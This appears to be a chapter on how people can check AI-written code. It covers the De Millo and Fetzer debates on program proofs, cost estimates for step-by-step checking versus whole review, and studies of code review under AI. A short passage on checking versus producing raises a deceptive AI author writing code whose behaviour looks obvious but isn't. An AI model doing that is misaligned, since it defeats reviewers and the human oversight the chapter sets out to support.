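De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they explain it to colleagues, find new proofs, generalise it, and use it in other work. They thought a formal proof about a program was too long and dull to go through that process. "Nobody is ever going to read it," they wrote, and they concluded that it couldn't give anyone confidence in the program. They also doubted that anyone would verify a large working system, or build a machine that could do so automatically.

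The forecast was wrong, since *Program Verification*, an early survey, already describes a verified communications program of more than 4,200 lines, and seL4 and CompCert were verified later. A proof can also give confidence without being readable, because many people can examine the checker's small core and run it on the proof themselves. The social process can then apply to the checker and the library instead of to each proof. De Millo and colleagues also expected that changing a program would mean starting its verification again. Bernstein found that after he changed an assumption, rechecking the proof by computer was much faster than by hand.

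Their argument about unread proofs still applies when the goal is understanding. The mathematicians who worked on the Erdős result connected it to earlier ideas, and others can build on those connections. Someone who only needs to know that a sorting function works doesn't need to understand the proof.

Two of their other objections have become more important. The first is that people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. The grounding regress is a version of this. The second is that a proof that a program meets its specification is useful only if the two were derived independently. If an AI misunderstands a request and then writes the specification, the program and the proof, all three will be consistent with each other. A person who writes or approves the specification before the AI starts on the program can prevent this,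 much as the conference organiser did by listing the requirements first.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection, although people often credit him with this one. He argued in his 1988 paper *Program Verification* that proofs apply to algorithms, which are abstract, while a running program is a physical process, and no proof can guarantee what a physical object will do. Kallel and El Louadi extend this to the gap between a formal statement and what people meant by it, but De Millo and colleagues had described that gap nine years before Fetzer's paper.

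Fetzer's paper provoked angry replies. One letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, objected that verification had never been offered as an absolute guarantee. Barwise gave a more useful answer in 1989, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. A proof is about a mathematical model of the computer, and it applies to the real machine to the extent that the model fits. The same is true whenever engineers use mathematics, and models of computers fit unusually well because people designed the machines. Paulson accepts Fetzer's argument only against someone who thinks verified software needs no testing.

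Fetzer was right that the guarantee depends on the model, but he was wrong to conclude that verification must fail. A proof of binary search in Java can be relied on only if it describes Java's numbers accurately, but an accurate description isn't difficult to write, and every later proof about a Java program can use it.

The harder problem is the length of the specification. Crocker (2019), in *Fetzer*, the same mailing-list discussion as Ladkin, argued that a specification should be much shorter than the program and so contain fewer mistakes. That is true of binary search and of OpenAI's ten results. De Millo and colleagues had already objected that real systems often have specifications about as long as the programs, and that these can change daily. Their example was the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. A proof checker could confirm that a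 payroll program applied every rate as written, but someone would still have to check that the rates were right.

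## When checking costs less than writing

Someone has to confirm the railway's pay rates whether a person or an AI writes the payroll program, so the choice between a step tree, whole review and direct writing depends mostly on the rest of the human work. A short formula can add up that work, though most of its inputs are guesses.

### Adding up the hours

For a step tree, the human time is

tree cost = S + N × R × (J + C) + F

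- S is the time people spend writing the specification, or reading one that an AI has drafted.
- N is the number of steps that people check.
- R is the average number of people who judge each step.
- J is the time one person takes to judge a step.
- C is the context cost, the time that person spends learning the definitions and surroundings.
- F is the time people spend on repairs after a rejection, such as reading the AI's corrected steps.

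For whole review, S and F remain in the total, and the middle part becomes the number of readers multiplied by the time each needs to read everything. The total for direct writing includes the hours of writing, plus the testing and reading needed to bring a person's own code to the same error rate.

The error rate that people are willing to accept determines R and the number of readers.

### A short routine

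This example uses the binary search, which has eleven lines and ten steps. The times and error rates below are assumptions. As in the 200-step example, a reviewer misses 10 per cent of faulty steps and rejects 2 per cent of sound ones. Each method may miss about one fault in eighty.

The tree meets that target if people judge each step until one verdict is two votes ahead, which takes 2.08 reviewers per step on average. If each reviewer needs two minutes to judge a step and one to learn its context, the checking takes 62 minutes. Whole review meets the target with two people who each read for ten minutes, if each independently misses a tenth of faults. The direct writer spends ten minutes testing, and a colleague spends ten minutes reading.

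| Minutes of human time | Step tree | Whole review | Direct writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Writing | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Checking | 62 | 20 | 20 |
| Repairs | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 77 | 35 | 45 |

The tree takes more than twice as long as whole review. The AI would have to justify the routine in three steps for the tree to match whole review, or in four to match direct writing. Even with no time spent on context, the tree would still take 57 minutes.

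Experienced readers have an advantage here that the number of steps doesn't capture. Teodorescu suggests measuring how hard code is for a particular person by counting only the conclusions that the person can't carry over from similar code seen before. By that measure a familiar loop costs almost nothing to read, while a step tree charges the full price for every step, familiar or not. (Familiarity is also how the overflow in binary search survived for so long, so the assumption that each reader misses only a tenth of faults may be generous.)

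### A safety-critical component

Suppose an AI has written 2,000 lines of code that calculate the dose for a hospital infusion pump, and the manufacturer will let through no more than one fault in 600.

Guides to formal code inspection commonly recommend reading no more than about 200 lines an hour, and less for difficult code. At 100 lines an hour, reading 2,000 lines takes 20 hours. If each reader misses 40 per cent of the faults in a program that long, seven independent readers will all miss a given fault about once in 610 times, after 140 hours of reading in total.

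For the tree, people judge each step until one verdict leads by three votes. This lets through about one fault in 730 and takes an average of 3.1 reviewers per step. Each reviewer spends three minutes learning the context and two minutes judging, so a step takes about 16 minutes of human time. At one step per line, the 2,000 steps would take 521 hours. If four fifths of them only apply rules that people have already approved, a program can confirm those, and people would need 104 hours to review the remaining 400.

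| Hours of human time | Tree, 400 steps for people | Tree, all 2,000 steps | Whole review | Direct writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Writing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Checking | 104 | 521 | 140 | 140 |
| Repairs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 224 | 641 | 260 | 660 |

The full tree takes only slightly less time than writing the component by hand, and more than twice as long as whole review. The shorter tree is faster than both, but only if someone else has already approved the rules. In the earlier example, approving twelve rules took 120 hours. The shorter tree saves 36 hours on each component, so a manufacturer that approves the rules itself saves time overall from the fourth component onwards.

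With these figures, the tree and whole review cost the same when people have to check about 540 steps. The costs of the specification and the repairs cancel out because both methods need them. The next table gives the break-even number after halving or doubling one input at a time, with the number of readers or reviewers adjusted to keep to one fault in 600.

| Input | Assumed value | Break-even steps if halved | Break-even steps if doubled |
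|---|---|---|---|
| Faults missed by someone reading the whole component | 40% | 310 | 2,230 |
| Reading speed | 100 lines an hour | 1,080 | 270 |
| Context cost per step | 3 minutes | 770 | 340 |
| Judging time per step | 2 minutes | 670 | 380 |
| Faults missed by a reviewer of one step | 10% | 540 | 320 |

The comparison depends most on the share of faults that people miss when they review the code as a whole. A reader who misses 20 per cent needs three more readers to reach the target, but one who misses 80 per cent needs 28 more, and even a tree with a step for every line takes less work than that. The miss rate is also hard to measure, because a rate from one company's code may not apply to another's.

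The calculation also assumes that all these people miss faults independently. If everybody misses the same 5% of faults, neither seven readers nor any number of step reviewers will get the pump's risk down to one in 600. The manufacturer would then need a different kind of check, such as tests or a formal proof.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

These cases rest on a general belief that checking work is easier than doing it. The most precise form of this belief comes from computer science, where NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly.

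Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, applies the idea to AI. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Wei lists five conditions that make training easier:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
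- Solutions to the same problem can be ranked from worse to better.

The law is about training, and a task can meet all five conditions without saving a person any time. A computer with good tests can grade thousands of programs a minute, but somebody has to write the tests first. Wei describes this as doing research on a task in advance, and it is worth the effort only if there are enough solutions to check.

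Wei also gives examples where checking is no faster than doing the task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them. Following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

Some alignment researchers go further and argue the belief that checking is generally easier than writing comes from a biased sample, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Their counterexample is checking whether a program ever stops. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

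The usual reply is that the customer can reject a program whose behaviour is unclear and ask the AI for one that obviously stops. Critics answer that this fails against a deceptive author, who will look for a program whose behaviour seems obvious but isn't. Defenders reply that a second AI can look for the trick. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that a person can judge a bug much more easily once a model has pointed it out. That is true, but fixing one bug after another doesn't establish that none are left.

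Three simple examples help to separate these claims.

Sorting 1,000 shuffled cards with an efficient method takes around 9,000 comparisons, while confirming the order takes 999, about a ninth as many. The checker must also make sure that no card has gone missing. Checking that a program sorts every possible list correctly is much harder, because nobody can go through every list. Someone who wants that assurance needs an argument about the program or must check each list it produces.

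Recovering two large primes from their product can be hard, as the 600-digit number in the debate example showed. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that a computer can confirm a proposed pair in a split second. Checking becomes the harder part when the task is to produce a number with exactly two prime factors. Anyone can make one by multiplying two primes, but a person who sees only the product would have to factor it to be sure it qualifies. If the maker also hands over the primes, checking is easy again.

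A reviewer can show that a program is insecure by demonstrating one attack, but showing that it is secure means ruling out every possible attack, and a hundred failed attempts don't do that. A careful author has an advantage over the reviewer, because the author can write the program in a style that makes its security easy to show. For example, many websites let visitors write comments in a simple markup language instead of HTML, because it is hard to tell whether an arbitrary piece of HTML is harmless.

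The critics are right about finished work that comes without an explanation. Their argument is much weaker when the customer demands evidence along with the work, as the maker of the two-prime number can provide. A step tree is evidence of this kind, and the reviewer can reject a tree that is too hard to follow. But even if a valid tree for a secure program exists, it might take longer to read than a person would need to write a simpler program. Someone also has to write the specification. The same critics say that stating precisely what a program should do is often about as much work as writing it, and the closer that is to true, the less work is saved compared with writing the program directly.

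### What people spend on reviewing code today

Research on AI-written code can improve the estimates for reviewing code as a whole and for writing it directly. It doesn't cover step trees, so we can't use it to estimate how long people take to judge single steps.

The best-controlled figures on time come from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on large projects they had worked on for five years on average. A coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer.

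Screen recordings suggest that the developers spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, review would take about eleven minutes, more than half of the extra time. The developers also saved some time on typing and searching, so review alone doesn't explain the slowdown. But it helps explain why writing code directly can be faster for people who know a project very well. They already have the context they need, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks the developers knew best.

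These results are old, and METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to update them, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took 18 per cent less time for the returning developers and 4 per cent less for the new ones, though both uncertainty ranges include a small slowdown. METR calls the data unreliable. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

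Developers themselves report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and that the value of their work had risen by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. METR warns against taking these answers at face value, since the developers in its first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. Reports that checking a step tree felt quick should be treated with the same caution.

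None of these figures isolates the time that someone other than the author spends on review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The study followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. Output was counted in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the program.

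| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved the rest without comment. By these figures, roughly nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review.

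Changes labelled as AI-written also took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to merging, when a change becomes part of the program, than other changes of the same size by the same author. This includes waiting time, so people didn't necessarily spend 20 per cent longer reading.

The company seems to have saved money by reviewing less code, and the quality measures that He and colleagues had didn't get worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. These results don't show that the lost review was worthless, because He and colleagues say their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A comparison at equal reliability requires a count of the faults that got through, and reversals are a poor substitute. The company was also an unusually favourable setting for AI, with no limit on its developers' use of the tools.

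Results from other projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests written by a person with an AI were closed without any explicit review.

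In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 per cent of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Many reviewers now use AI to cope. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers use it to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25 per cent use it to decide which changes deserve attention. This resembles using an opponent to pick out a disputed step, except that the AI isn't penalised for overlooking a fault and the author hasn't laid out an argument for it to attack.

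The effect is visible in finished software too. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With autonomous coding agents, the newest kind of tool, the number of saved changes to code rose by 180 per cent, but the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and the number of releases by 30 per cent. They attribute the difference to human work that AI hasn't replaced. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that if AI effort becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to human effort, developers shift the mix towards AI by only about 2.5 per cent. The human work includes review, deciding what to build and getting it to users, and the estimate doesn't separate them.

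### When the code is nearly free

If an AI can write the pump component in an afternoon, the 400 hours needed to write it directly matter only to someone who refuses to use the AI. For everyone else, the practical alternatives to a step tree are reviewing the component as a whole or not reviewing it. People can also ask for far more code when it takes so little time to write.

Epoch AI looked at contributions to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool whose source code is public. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced changes that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI, according to estimates by three AI models. If reading code takes a quarter as long as writing it unaided, reading one such day's output would take more than six hours, most of a colleague's working day.

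A port, which rewrites an existing program in another programming language, can be far larger. In July 2026 an AI-written port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, came to 535,496 lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,700 hours to read it once. At four hours of close reading a day, that is about 670 working days, or nearly three years.

| How people might check 535,496 lines | Human hours |
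|---|---|
| One reader, 200 lines an hour | 2,700 |
| Seven readers, 100 lines an hour, as for the pump | 37,500 |
| Step tree, one step per line, as for the pump | 139,000 |
| The same tree, with people checking a fifth of the steps | 28,000 |

No project is likely to spend 28,000 hours on this, even if it takes less work than the other way of reaching the pump's standard. A tree for a program of this size is practical only if people read a tiny part of it, so methods that cut N matter far more than helping people judge each step faster.

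A port does have one advantage over new code, because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Developers can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results, and they can reuse the old program's tests. This is the advance work Wei describes, and the earlier developers have already done it. These checks won't reveal a difference that no test triggers, and a port that matches the old program will also reproduce its mistakes.

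The other option is to check different parts to different standards. In *AI-assisted programming for spmd_types*, the developer ezyang reads every line an AI writes for one project and finds that this reading is the bottleneck. But ezyang worries more about the boundaries between modules and the interfaces that other people's programs rely on than about a bug inside a single function, which is easy to fix later. If 1 per cent of the Bun port needed the pump's standard, seven readers could cover those 5,355 lines in 375 hours. The rest would get only tests and whatever reading people had time for. This is reasonable when faults are easy to repair, as long as nobody claims the whole program passed the stricter review.

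ezyang also reviews a plan before the AI writes any code, because the plan is shorter. Rejecting a bad design at that stage saves reading an implementation of it. And ezyang can review quickly only because of long experience in the field and a full picture of the design, so the same routine would cost a newcomer much more.

### Checking again after a change

Whenever a program changes, people have to work out what to check again. A step tree records which steps depend on which, so software can list the steps that a change affects.

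In the repaired binary search, for example, the new line 5 changes the reason for step 10 but not its conclusion, so the four steps that depend on that conclusion don't need rechecking. Rechecking one step takes about six minutes at the rates assumed above, compared with 20 minutes for two people to read the routine again.

A change to the invariant would affect six of the ten steps, and a change to the specification can be worse. Suppose the function now has to return the first position that holds the key. In the array 3, 8, 8, 15, 21, 40, a search for 8 returns position 2, but the first 8 is at position 1. Step 3 no longer establishes what the user wants, and the AI has to change both the code and the tree.

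For the infusion pump, suppose a typical change alters 50 lines, and each of the seven readers must read another 150 to understand them. That takes 14 hours in total. If the change affects 20 steps of the tree, rechecking them takes about five hours. The full tree initially took 381 hours more than whole review, so it makes up the difference after 44 such changes. But a change that undermines a fact on which 200 steps depend takes 52 hours to recheck, and a few of those would cancel the savings. Whether a tree is worth keeping up to date depends on how often changes stay local, which depends partly on how the AI designed the program.

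The list of affected steps is only as reliable as the recorded connections. None of the ten steps states the assumption that nothing else changes the array during a search, so if a later version broke that assumption, the software would report that the tree is unaffected. A person reading the new code might notice, so it makes sense to have someone check whether each change breaks an unstated assumption, and to count that work as part of the checking.

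Checked parts can also be reused across programs. If a hundred programs use the binary search, its 77 minutes come to 46 seconds per program. Reuse spreads the 35 minutes of whole review in the same way, so it doesn't favour the tree by itself. But the tree also lists the conditions each program has to meet, such as that the array is sorted and that nothing else changes it during the search. Each program then needs a step showing that it meets them. If a library has passed review without such a list, each new user has to work out what the reviewers assumed.
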